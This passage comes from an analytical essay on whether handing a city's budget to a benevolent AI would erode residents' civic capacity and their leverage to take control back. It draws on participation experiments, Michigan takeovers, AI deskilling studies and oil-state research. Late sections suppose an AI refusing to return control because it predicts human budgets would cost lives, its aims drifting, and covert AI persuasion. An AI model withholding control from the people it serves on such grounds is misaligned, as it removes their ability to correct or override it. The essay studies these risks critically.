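If the city tried the AI for five years, it would learn little about the long run, because even a people that made no decisions would keep more than three quarters of its capacity. Recovery is slow too. Suppose people make a tenth of the decisions for 16 years and then take all of them back. Capacity fell below 0.9 in the third year, but it takes another 32 years to climb back above that level. (Whether the AI would let them take the decisions back is a separate question, which depends on their leverage.)

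p is fixed in the model, but Tocqueville and Pateman would expect people to hand over more as they become less capable. If the share people keep is always nine tenths of their current capacity (p = 0.9 × C), capacity falls by 0.5% a year. It then takes about 139 years to halve, but it keeps falling toward zero instead of levelling off.

The economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini (2006) applied an equation of the same form to whole countries in *Democratic Capital*. Their "democratic capital" builds up in years of democracy and decays in years of autocracy. Using records for about 150 countries over as many as 150 years, they estimated that it decays by 1% to 6% a year, depending on which other factors they included. If the city's capacity faded at those rates while people made a tenth of the decisions, it would fall below 0.5 in year 14 at 6% and in year 81 at 1%.

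These rates are only a rough guide. Persson and Tabellini calculated democratic capital from each country's history of regimes, not from what its citizens could do. They found that countries with more of it were less likely to lose their democracy. However, when they compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of its own history reversed. They suspected this happened because the comparison excluded many countries, including every long-lived democracy that had never lapsed, but they did not settle the question. Living under a dictator and living under a benevolent AI may both leave citizens without practice at governing themselves, but the two differ in many other ways.

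### What would test it?

Testing the model would require measuring p and C separately. Counting signatures would overstate p if officials approve drafts without reading them. Researchers could instead record how often people change the AI's drafts and whether those changes affect where money goes. They would also have to decide how to weight decisions, since Tocqueville would give a hundred small decisions more weight than one large one.

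Tracking civic capacity requires at least four measures, because its parts could decline at different rates. Budget staff could write a plan without the AI once a year for outside auditors to grade. Surveyors could ask residents to predict how a proposed spending limit would affect their own services. Each year, researchers could also count the associations that changed a public decision and the residents who volunteered for unpaid public duties.

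Comparing cities that use AI with cities that don't wouldn't show whether delegation weakens capacity, because cities that already struggle to write budgets have more reason to delegate. A better test would first measure capacity in cities that all want the AI, then randomly choose which ones get it earlier and follow them all for at least ten years. If capacity held up in cities whose people made few decisions, the model would be wrong. Nobody has run such a test, so the available evidence comes from people who handed over other kinds of work.

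### Does politics make people worse?

The philosopher Jason Brennan denies that people would lose much by giving up political participation. In a passage from *Against Democracy* quoted in Economics Detective (2016), he says researchers have tested Mill's hypothesis and the results are "largely negative". He believes most common forms of political engagement "tend to stultify and corrupt us". He divides most citizens into "hobbits", who know almost nothing about politics, and "hooligans", who know more but treat it like supporting a team. In his view, taking part tends to turn people into hooligans, and discussion can make them more extreme. If he is right, residents would benefit from an AI that relieved them of politics.

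According to a critical review of *Against Democracy* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Brennan overstates the negative evidence. Researchers usually describe the findings on deliberation as mixed and say the results depend heavily on how organizers design it. Results have been quite positive when small groups of citizens listen to experts with different views.

The review also argues that voters can act on good information despite knowing little, by following better-informed friends, parties and newspapers, and by relying on others to alert them when something goes wrong. If so, much of a people's civic capacity lies in its institutions rather than in individuals. That makes the erosion argument harder to dismiss, because an AI manager could weaken those institutions even if voters themselves stayed the same. For example, a newspaper has little reason to employ a city hall reporter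 if officials there no longer make decisions.

Brennan's objection also concerns character more than ability. Practice may keep people capable of governing without making them wise or kind. The people he calls hooligans may be unpleasant and biased, but they can organize a campaign and remove a mayor. Athens gave its citizens more practice in government than almost any modern state does, yet according to the historian Thucydides, its assembly once voted to execute all the men of Mytilene and enslave the women and children.

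### The village and the nation

*Can Voting Make You Intellectually Vicious?* (2026) makes a narrower argument about voting. It holds that people become intellectually responsible through habit, and that a voter should have good reason to believe her choice serves the common good at least as well as the alternatives. In a national election, she has little incentive to make sure. The paper cites estimates that becoming informed enough takes at least 100 hours and that the chance of casting the deciding vote is at best about 1 in 10 million, even in a close American national election. If her time is worth $20 an hour, the better result would have to be worth $20 billion to her to justify the time. Many people therefore vote carelessly and make a habit of it. Siscoe (2024), in *Can Voting Make You a Bad Person?*, adds that the habit can spread, making it easier to excuse a favored candidate's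 faults.

The paper contrasts this with a village of 250 people who vote on how to share water and who should keep watch at night. Villagers learn most of what they need by living there. The argument therefore weakens the claim that elections educate citizens, but it doesn't weaken Tocqueville's case for involving citizens in small affairs. It also doesn't settle whether public debate educates citizens better than voting does, or whether voting builds other virtues, such as humility.

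This is a reason to doubt that a referendum on the AI's goals every few years would keep the city's residents practiced at governing themselves. A million people would vote on a complicated question that hardly any of them had a reason to study, so the city would have kept the form of participation that teaches residents the least.

### Could an AI raise civic capacity?

Good management might also make people better at governing themselves. Someone with two jobs may not have time to go to budget hearings, and Pateman herself thought that people need a good deal of economic equality to have the independence and security to take part as equals. An AI that ended poverty would provide that independence and security, so Sætra's suggestion that more people might take part under an AI technocracy is plausible.

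Mill expected people whose material needs were met to turn to the amusements of private life. He may have been too pessimistic, but free time helps people govern themselves only if they have something to decide. Someone who gains ten free hours a week but has no vote on anything will probably spend them on something other than politics.

Tutoring is more promising. An AI could explain a planning document in plain language, or let residents practice on last year's budget and see what their cuts would have done. Suppose this doubles what people learn from each decision, so that the last term in the model becomes 0.10 × p, with capacity still limited to 1. If people make a tenth of the decisions, capacity falls below 0.5 in year 20 instead of year 16. But they need to make only a quarter of the decisions, instead of half, to keep it from ever falling below that level. On these assumptions, tutoring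 reduces how much practice people need but doesn't eliminate the need for it.

Cosmos Institute accepts that AI can make it easier to take part, but says that no AI can form citizens, because forming them requires sharing responsibility for real consequences with other people. This claim seems too strong when applied to skills, since pilots learn much in simulators. It is more convincing when applied to public concern and associations, because a resident practicing alone on an imaginary budget has no neighbors to persuade and nobody to answer to.

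Mill also replied that real education makes people want to control their own affairs, a point that applies to any ruler who offers to educate the people. As an example, he noted that the Jesuits had taught the French philosophers of the eighteenth century. If a benevolent AI taught the city's residents to govern, they should therefore ask to take back control of the budget. If they had not asked after thirty years, Mill would have concluded that the teaching had failed.

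## What does the evidence say about losing that ability?

No AI has managed a society, but researchers have studied people living under rules that others made for them, cities whose elected officials lost control of the budget, and doctors who stopped using an AI they were used to. None of these people lived under a benevolent manager, so the results apply only partly to the imaginary city.

### A fine the players voted for

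In DeepMind's allocation games, players couldn't write their own rules. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, let some players decide a rule by vote and overrode other players' votes at random. The 276 participants, all Brown University undergraduates, played in groups of four. In each round, each player in a pair chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the other player earned 10. A player therefore always earned more by defecting, and by the tenth round only about 7% of players cooperated.

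Each group then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48. A computer determined at random whether the votes counted. If they didn't count, it also determined at random whether the group got the fine. Players learned whether the votes or the computer had decided the outcome. Groups that vote for a fine probably contain more cooperative people than groups that don't. Because the override was random, Dal Bó and colleagues could compare players who had voted the same way and separate the effect of choosing the rule from the effect of being more cooperative to begin with. The table shows how many players cooperated in the first round under the fine.

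| Player's own vote | Group voted the fine in | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Only about 24% of the fine's supporters cooperated in groups without it. The fine raised supporters' cooperation by 58 percentage points when the group had chosen it and by 34 points when the computer had. The estimated gap between supporters in these two conditions stayed at 20 points or more for all ten remaining rounds.

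One likely reason is what players expected of each other. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating under the fine earns 50q + 10(1 − q) on average and defecting earns 48q + 40(1 − q), so cooperating earns more only if q is above 30/32, or about 94%. A group that has chosen the fine may find it easier to believe that everyone means to cooperate. *The Democracy Effect*, a later reanalysis, fits this explanation. It confirmed the result in the same data but found no such effect in an experiment where people worked for pay that didn't depend on anyone else's effort.

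If the result carries over to a city, an AI's rules would work less well than the same rules passed by a vote, at least where residents depend on one another to comply. But it may well not carry over. The participants were students who spent half an hour in a laboratory, and the 82% and 58% figures come from only 55 and 33 people, respectively. Having one vote in four also feels different from having one in several hundred thousand, and Dal Bó and colleagues think their findings are most useful for small settings such as villages and firms. The experiment also measured only whether people follow rules, so it doesn't show whether they can still make them.

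### Firewood and village roads

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, looked for a related effect among people who live off a shared resource, using a game in three villages in rural Colombia. Participants decided how much time to spend gathering firewood from a nearby forest, knowing that gathering more would erode the soil and spoil the local water, as EconPort's *A Crowding out Experiment in Rural Colombia* describes. Without regulation, villagers balanced their own interests against the group's. When the researchers introduced a weak outside regulation, villagers began to choose more selfishly, so the regulation did not make everyone better off in the way standard economic theory predicted.

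The villagers may have seen restraint as something they owed their neighbors until an outsider turned it into a rule with a penalty. But the regulation was weak, and an AI that could track every bundle of firewood would enforce limits much better. Villagers would then keep to the limit whether or not they still cared about the forest, so any loss of restraint would stay hidden until the AI stopped enforcing the rule. The game was too short to show whether such a loss would last.

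In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) studied how Indonesian villages in a development program chose real infrastructure projects, many of them for roads, water or sanitation. Olken randomly assigned some villages to choose at meetings of representatives, as usual, and others to hold a direct vote. About 80% of villagers voted, roughly twenty times the usual participation in meetings.

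Villagers who could vote were much more satisfied, knew more about the project and said they were more willing to contribute to it. Yet Olken found that voting had a much smaller effect on which projects the villages chose. People therefore seem to value a vote even when it hardly changes the result, which counts against the idea that an AI could keep residents content by choosing what they would have chosen anyway. The main weakness of this evidence here is that Olken compared two ways for a village to decide for itself, so no outsider took the decision away. Satisfaction is also closer to perceived legitimacy than to civic capacity.

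### The contrary result from Sierra Leone

If taking part builds the ability to govern, as Pateman argued, giving people more practice should make them better at acting together. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) tested almost exactly this idea in Sierra Leone. After the civil war, an aid program funded local projects and required communities to involve women and other marginalized groups in running them. The researchers assigned the program at random and looked for signs that people had learned by doing. They wrote down their analysis plan in advance so they couldn't later pick whichever measure looked good. The study covered 2,832 households in 236 villages between 2005 and 2009, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Community Driven Development in Sierra Leone*.

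The program improved local public goods in the short run, but Casey and colleagues found no sustained effect on whether villages raised money together, how they made decisions, or how much women took part in local affairs. A follow-up eleven years after the program began found large gains in public goods and trade, but only modest ones in institutions.

This study is the strongest evidence here against the idea that participation reliably teaches self-government. It had a large sample and random assignment, and it measured something close to lasting civic capacity, which the experiments in Indonesia and at Brown did not. It suggests that people respond when asked but don't necessarily become better at organizing themselves.

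This result is limited evidence about an AI manager for two reasons. First, the program added some participation, while an AI would remove it, and the effects need not be equal and opposite. People who already know how to run a village may gain little from more meetings but lose a great deal if all the meetings stop. Second, the gains might have been too slow to see. In the invented model of civic capacity from the discussion of Mill and Pateman, suppose a village has long made half of its own decisions and now makes 60% of them. After four years, its capacity has risen by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which few surveys could detect. The result is therefore strong evidence against a quick effect of practice and weaker evidence against a slow one. Still, given this result, a city worried about losing capacity probably couldn't fix the problem with a few years of citizens' committees.

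### When Michigan suspended local democracy

Michigan's emergency managers are the closest real case to handing over a city's budget. The state appoints them to run cities and school districts in financial trouble. A 2011 law let the state remove all authority from local elected officials, according to a Michigan State University paper. ProPublica counts ten municipalities that have had at least one emergency manager since 2000.

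In November 2012, 82% of Detroit's voters supported repealing the law, according to The Nation's *Austerity’s Cruelest Cut*. The repeal passed statewide, but the legislature soon enacted a replacement, and Detroit had an emergency manager the following year.

Voter turnout in Detroit did not collapse when an emergency manager left elected officials nearly powerless. In November 2013, with the manager in charge, a little over 25% of voters took part in the mayoral election. Michigan Public's *Voter turnout tops expectations in Detroit* (2013) reports that this was about the same as in 2009 and higher than the city clerk had predicted. Turnout had been much higher in earlier mayoral elections, but most of the decline came before the manager arrived. But Detroiters knew that managers are temporary, so they were choosing a mayor who would probably regain real power. One election in one city can't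 show much, and Michigan seems to lack a systematic comparison of turnout before and after its takeovers.

There is better data on a milder change in Ohio, the growth of charter schools, which receive public money but don't answer to the local elected school board. Cook, Kogan and colleagues (2019) studied this growth in *Government Privatization and Political Participation*. Each additional percentage point of students in charter schools was associated with about 2.5% to 4% fewer votes in school board elections, according to Education Week (2019). The decline was concentrated in districts with many poor and minority students. Turnout in other elections hardly changed.

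That pattern fits only part of Tocqueville's theory. People seem to lose interest in a body that decides less, but they don't become passive about politics in general. Parents whose children moved to charter schools also had less at stake in the board's decisions, so even the drop in school board voting may reflect a sensible change of focus rather than a loss of ability. People still ran the schools that left the board's control, and parents could lobby them or move their children to another school.

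### Flint and Camden

Turnout may matter less than whether residents can still organize. Nickels, Clark and Wood (2019), in *Scholars Exchange*, compared state takeovers in Flint, Michigan, and Camden, New Jersey. Grassroots groups in both cities resisted at first. In Camden, the takeover came with state development money, mostly tied to the city's universities and hospitals, and over time the money drew the groups into the new arrangements. Flint got no such money, and its activists stayed outside the new arrangements and used protests and lawsuits.

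While Flint was under emergency management, officials made decisions about its water supply that led to lead contamination. The opposition was well organized by then. It drew attention to the crisis and helped break up the alliance of large nonprofits that had worked with the managers. In an earlier dissertation on Flint, Nickels also found that opponents had created new ways to gain power once the usual ones were closed.

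The comparison supports Mill's claim that a good despot can do more harm than a bad one. The takeover that offered people something weakened their opposition, while the one that offered only austerity left it intact or even strengthened it. A benevolent AI would be much more generous than New Jersey was, so this evidence suggests it would threaten the imaginary city's tenants' unions and library groups more than Flint's managers threatened its activists.

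But this comparison covers only two cities, which differed in other ways, and it doesn't measure how strong their associations were. The sociologist Louise Seamster, replying in the same exchange, suggests that the water crisis may have done more than the activists to break up the alliance. Camden's groups may also have joined in because they liked how the money was being used. If so, they hadn't lost the ability to resist, and nobody tested whether they could have used it.

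Some effects outlasted the managers. Flint's manager suspended public comments at council meetings and abolished the ombudsman's office and the citizens' advisory boards. The Society Pages reports that access to decision-makers remained worse after such takeovers ended. Seamster adds that temporary managers can close buildings, sell property, and write budgets and contracts for the years after they leave. A city that gets its powers back may therefore control less than it did before.

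Michigan also shows why before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret. A University of Michigan study led by Sara Hughes found that the state was more likely to take over cities with larger Black populations and a heavier reliance on state funding. According to Seamster, half of Michigan's Black residents had no local democracy in 2014, compared with about 2% of its white residents. Residents of these cities had reasons to distrust the state apart from any loss of practice at government.

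The managers were not especially competent, either. *Decree or democracy?* compared eight state takeovers with similar governments in financial trouble and found healthier budgets in the short run, mainly because managers cut spending, but no significant improvement in long-run finances. Chalkbeat's *Struggling schools don’t get a boost from state takeovers, study shows* reports on a study of 35 school districts under state control that found no general academic gain. People have a reason to stay organized when they can see that a manager is failing, and they would lose that reason if an AI managed their resources very well.

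### Polyps in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, whether doctors had the AI depended on the date of the examination. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

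Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and found no significant loss of skill (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted polyps of at least 5 millimeters instead of adenomas, so the two countries' percentages aren't directly comparable.

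| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The middle column gives reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole Polish result. Even with the AI's help, Polish doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps they relied on the AI so heavily that they did worse with it than they had alone. But the centers had also become much busier. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. Busier doctors and a different mix of patients could both have lowered detection. The largest falls also came at the centers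 that started highest, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they acknowledge these problems and call for better-designed trials.

The Norwegian trial is also less reassuring than its headline result. Within the margin of error, experienced doctors' detection rate could have fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%, so the trial could have missed a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. AI didn't significantly improve their detection either, and doctors who barely relied on it had little to lose. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

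Together, these studies suggest that a fast, severe loss of skill is unlikely to be universal among experienced doctors, but they don't rule out a moderate loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, similarly concludes that the evidence of harm doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

### Fractions and puzzles

Laboratory experiments avoid many of the Polish study's problems by randomly assigning people to use AI, but they are very short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, 585 American adults solved three easy fraction problems alone and then worked through 11 more. About half of the participants had an AI assistant for those 11, and the assistant already had the solutions. Everyone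 then did three final problems without help. The AI group solved 71% of these and the control group 77%.

(In the first experiment the gap was much larger, at 57% against 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying answers. The second experiment fixed this.)

Results in the AI group depended on how people said they had used it.

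| Group | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| AI, mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| AI, for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| AI available but not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so we can't conclude that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers isn't. Those in the last row, who ignored the AI, worked under nearly the same conditions as the control group and still did much better, so something about them must explain the difference. Some of the answer-seekers' poor results may likewise reflect who they were, though the groups' scores on the first three problems were similar.

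Two other experiments also suggest that skill loss depends on how people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more help with logic puzzles when asking was made easier, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. How much they still reasoned for themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no significant harm from access to AI. Fewer than 40% of participants who had the AI without added feedback ever asked it for a complete answer. Those who got feedback that helped them regulate their use of the AI took fewer complete answers and did better unaided.

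These results modestly support having the city's budget staff write their own draft before they open the AI's. But all of the experiments measured immediate performance on small tasks, and participants had little reason to care about the outcome. Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes and paid people the same regardless of how many problems they solved. Budget analysts might behave differently, whether or not their careers still depend on their skill.

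### Political judgment

Working with fractions is very different from taking part in politics, and studies of AI and citizens have mostly measured opinions or intentions, not ability. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who let language models form their opinions may become worse at reasoning for themselves, but it doesn't measure whether this happens.

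The most realistic experiment concerns a different fear, that an AI people use every day could quietly steer them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot. For some of them, it covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their opinions had barely moved, while a single openly persuasive conversation had a far larger effect. One obstacle to covert persuasion was that people seldom talk to chatbots about politics. Only about 0.7% of conversations concerned that year's midterm elections. These results are mildly reassuring about the independence of voters' opinions, but they are little evidence of whether voters could run a city, since people can keep their views while forgetting how to act on them.

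AI can also increase participation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested conversations in which a model tried to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing that purpose. An AI manager could presumably use the same method to fill its public hearings, but residents who came because the AI persuaded them would have had little practice at deciding what deserved their attention or at persuading others.

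Other people may stay away because AI is involved. In a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that participants were less willing to join a public discussion, and expected it to be worse, when they read that it would use AI. The effect depended on their attitudes toward AI, so skeptics could be missing from the meetings that decide how much to delegate to it. However, participants only stated their intentions, and some who said they were unwilling might well have attended.

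### From one person's skill to a people's capacity

Even solid evidence that AI makes individuals less skilled wouldn't show that a people had become less able to govern itself. Most residents of any city have never been able to write a budget, but the city can still produce one because a few people know how and the others know whom to ask.

Suppose a city has to do five jobs to take its budget back: forecast revenue, cost services, draft the ordinance, negotiate with departments and win over the council. If it has one person for each job, and each has a 90% chance of still being able to do it, the chance that all five can is only 59% (0.9⁵). With two equally skilled people for each job, the chance that at least one can do each job is 95%. But the 95% assumes that people lose their abilities independently. If everyone learned to rely on the same AI, the second forecaster has probably forgotten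 the same things as the first, and the extra staff add much less.

A people can also lose capacity while every individual keeps their skills. When Flint's manager abolished the ombudsman, residents still knew how to complain but had one less place to take their complaints. At Brown, students with the same abilities cooperated less when a computer had imposed the rule, probably because they expected different things of one another. No test of individual skill would detect that change. The Camden comparison, despite its weaknesses, is therefore better evidence about a people's capacity than the colonoscopy studies are.

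The two also change on different timescales. These studies measure how quickly trained people lose a skill. The Polish doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and even the newer doctors in Norway had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. After thirty years of AI budgets, most of the city's staff would have joined after the AI arrived, and some would never have written a budget without it.

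## Could people still take back control?

Suppose a city delegates its budget entirely to an AI but has its staff write their own version every year, and after ten years they are as skilled as ever. If voters then want control of the budget back and the AI doesn't return it, the staff's skill won't be enough. Voters would also need leverage, which people can lose even if they keep their skills.

### Why rulers have needed people

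In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without human work and thought. People also steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the dependence matters more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

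A state that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order, and officials and judges, who use their own judgment when they apply the law. AI that replaces all these people removes the limits they place on the state. This can happen without any AI seizing power, because each company or agency that replaces its staff with something cheaper is following its own incentives, and those that refuse fall behind.

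Suppose residents pay 80% of the imaginary city's revenue. If they withhold a quarter of that money, the city loses 20% of its income and has to negotiate. Ten years later, a levy on automated businesses supplies most of the revenue and residents pay only 10%. The same refusal now costs the city 2.5% of its income, which it could lose in an ordinary bad year. Bus drivers also can't pressure the city by striking if the buses drive themselves.

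Paying everyone a share of the wealth that AI produces would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could make the political problem worse. A government funded by its residents' taxes depends on them. If residents lived on government payments, they would depend on the government, which would give it leverage over them.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe a similar loss of incentive. States build schools, roads and courts partly because educated and secure citizens produce more that the state can tax. Parents may still want human teachers once AI does most work, but the state will have less reason to pay for them. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies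 came to supply a share as large as oil's in these countries, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

Adam Smith remarked that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest. An earlier essay, *The benevolence of the butcher*, argues that people whose work nobody needs would have to rely on benevolence instead. A commenter replied that states collect taxes by threatening force, not by relying on companies' benevolence, and that voters keep formal power over the state. The commenter also doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive about 60% of national income. Machines that reliably follow legal orders might even make formal authority more dependable.

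This reply is strong if voters still have formal power over the AI. They keep that power under bounded delegation, so a city whose residents do no useful work could still vote on the AI's limits and expect the machines to obey. The reply depends on that power, which voters have given away under full delegation.

### What changes if the manager is benevolent?

Much of the argument about leverage concerns motives, but a benevolent manager doesn't need a selfish motive to treat people well. It would pay for schools even if graduates never paid tax. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe a future in which crime falls, public services improve and the government looks benevolent, although citizens can hardly influence it.

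Competition could still limit what such a manager can do. If one city's AI taxes automated businesses to support its residents, the businesses may move to a city whose AI doesn't. *The Intelligence Curse* makes the same point about states that try to fund a basic income. A planetary manager like Asimov's Machines wouldn't have this problem, but people would have nowhere to go if they disliked its rule.

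Leverage also gives people a remedy when something goes wrong, such as a drift in the AI's aims. Suppose the AI revises its idea of a good city a little each year as it learns more, until it gives almost no weight to residents' privacy. Residents could complain, but without leverage they could not make it protect their privacy.

The AI's owners could also change its aims. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that if a single actor holds all the power and turns out to be corrupt, or a later transfer of power goes wrong, "there is no recourse". An AI doesn't die of old age, but people sell companies and replace old models, so an AI manager that lasted fifty years might go through more transfers of power than a dynasty of kings.

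The AI's values could also stay the same while people's values change. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) calls this value lock-in, in which a system that learned its values in 2026 might still apply them in 2050. If the city's AI learned what a good street is from people who drove everywhere, it might keep building wide roads for their children, who want to walk.

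A benevolent AI that manages a city's budget might return control as soon as voters asked, unless it expected that doing so would harm them. Suppose it predicts, perhaps correctly, that a budget written by people would slow the ambulances and cause 30 more deaths a year. If it cares about residents, it then has a good reason to refuse. If it also values self-government, it will weigh that against the deaths, but the decision will still be the AI's, so the city could take back control only if the AI agreed that it should.

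### The city after ten years

In the first year of full delegation, the AI closes the $100 million shortfall and the budget office checks its work. By the third year, nobody has found a serious mistake, so this city, unlike the careful one above, stops replacing analysts who leave. If it has 60 analysts at that point and 8% leave each year, about 33 remain by year ten.

In year five the AI stops asking departments what they need, because its forecasts are more accurate. It also signs twenty-year contracts for buses and water treatment, which cost less than short ones. In year seven the levy on automated businesses raises more than the property tax for the first time, and the AI starts paying every resident $1,000 a year.

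All these decisions are sensible. In year ten the AI announces that it will close every library branch and deliver books by drone, and 60% of voters decide they want people to write the budget again. They would need at least five things:

- Staff: the 33 analysts haven't written a budget for years. The city also needs people who can run payroll, purchasing and payments during the changeover.
- Data: people need readable records of what each service costs and who uses it. For the last five years, the only such records may be the AI's own.
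- Legal power: voters need a legal way to revoke the delegation, a court that will enforce it, and control of the city's accounts and passwords. Even then, the bus and water contracts have fifteen years left to run.
- Money: the city has to keep the old system running while it builds a new one. Some businesses that pay the levy may leave if they came because the AI managed the city well.
- Agreement: a majority has to reject the AI and then agree on what replaces it. Residents who rely on the $1,000 may fear losing it.

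Civic capacity supplies the staff and much of the ability to use the data. The rest depends heavily on who controls the law, the accounts and the revenue. A city that lacks only one of these five may still fail to take back control. For example, a skilled budget office with full records can't pay nurses if the AI controls the bank accounts.

If a city had delegated its budget to an AI, the state could revoke the delegation, freeze the accounts and lend the city staff. Michigan used its power over cities to take authority away from local officials, but a state could use the same power to restore it. If a country had delegated its budget, its people would have no higher government to ask for help.

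Even a city that is free to rebuild its budget office may not do so. Sahoo describes a "capacity cascade", in which institutions keep moving money and experts to visible crises until they can no longer do long-term work. Below some threshold of capacity, rebuilding takes years of investment that must compete with urgent needs and with an AI that already does the job better. People keep their votes and formal authority, but no sensible institution would pay to make them effective. If rebuilding the city's budget office took $20 million a year for five years, the city could instead spend that money on something residents would notice, and the AI's budgets would probably still be better than the rebuilt office's.

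In Sahoo's computer simulation, capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a public register for contesting decisions only delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures follow from equations Sahoo chose, so they aren't forecasts for a real city. The process also starts with AI systems that allocate money to whatever attracts attention, which a benevolent manager wouldn't do.

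The point about the cost of rebuilding doesn't depend on that assumption, but it probably holds better in calm periods than in emergencies. Countries that neglected their armies for decades have rebuilt them at great expense when war threatened. A good AI manager rarely causes an emergency, so people might not have enough reason to rebuild until the manager's aims had changed.

### States that live on oil

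No state yet gets most of its income from AI, so both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* use the example of rentier states. These states get much of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their people's work. If the argument about leverage is right, they should be less democratic than others.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income, religion and several other factors. On a scale of democracy from 0 to 10, a state with oil exports worth about 45% of its economy, such as Kuwait or Nigeria, scored about 1.5 points lower because of the oil. New oil lowered scores more in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new field producing $10 billion a year lowered the predicted score by 0.93 points if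 the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Ross also tested whether taxes explained oil's effect. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and including those taxes in the model reduced oil's estimated effect by 17%. This supports the idea that taxpayers demand a say, but most of oil's effect remained. The effect of taxes faded within two or three years, which suggests that people who object to a tax do so soon after it is introduced.

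One weakness of these comparisons is that oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil. When Ross compared each country only with itself over time, oil's effect was no longer significant. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) also compared each country with itself, using much longer records. It found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and many of its results suggested that resources helped democracy.

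In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data, which go back to 1800, and concluded that each side was partly right. As late as 1949, only four countries produced significant amounts of oil, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits in poorer countries. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept contracts that gave governments better terms. Before this change, oil had no clear effect on democracy. After 1980, states without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The harmful effect also appeared when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time.

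This timing supports the argument about leverage, because oil seems to have done more harm once rulers controlled the revenue. If the same is true of AI, it matters whether the revenue goes to companies, to the government or directly to residents. But companies that kept the revenue would have power of their own, so leaving it with them wouldn't necessarily protect anyone.

Researchers still disagree about whether the resource curse exists. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied by region and institutions. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) argues that particular events in the Middle East and North Africa produced what others had mistaken for a global pattern.

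Another possibility is that oil stabilizes whatever regime is already in place, an idea that *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* traces through several studies. If AI revenue works the same way, it would help people keep control of their government if it arrived before they had handed that control over. After that, it would help keep them out.

### Oman, Norway and Alaska

Rulers of oil states usually want to stay in power and get rich, so the evidence about them applies only partly to a benevolent AI manager. An AI that wished people well wouldn't spend its revenue on secret police. But people who paid no taxes and received good services might still stop demanding a say in government, because that depends on how citizens respond, whatever the ruler's motives.

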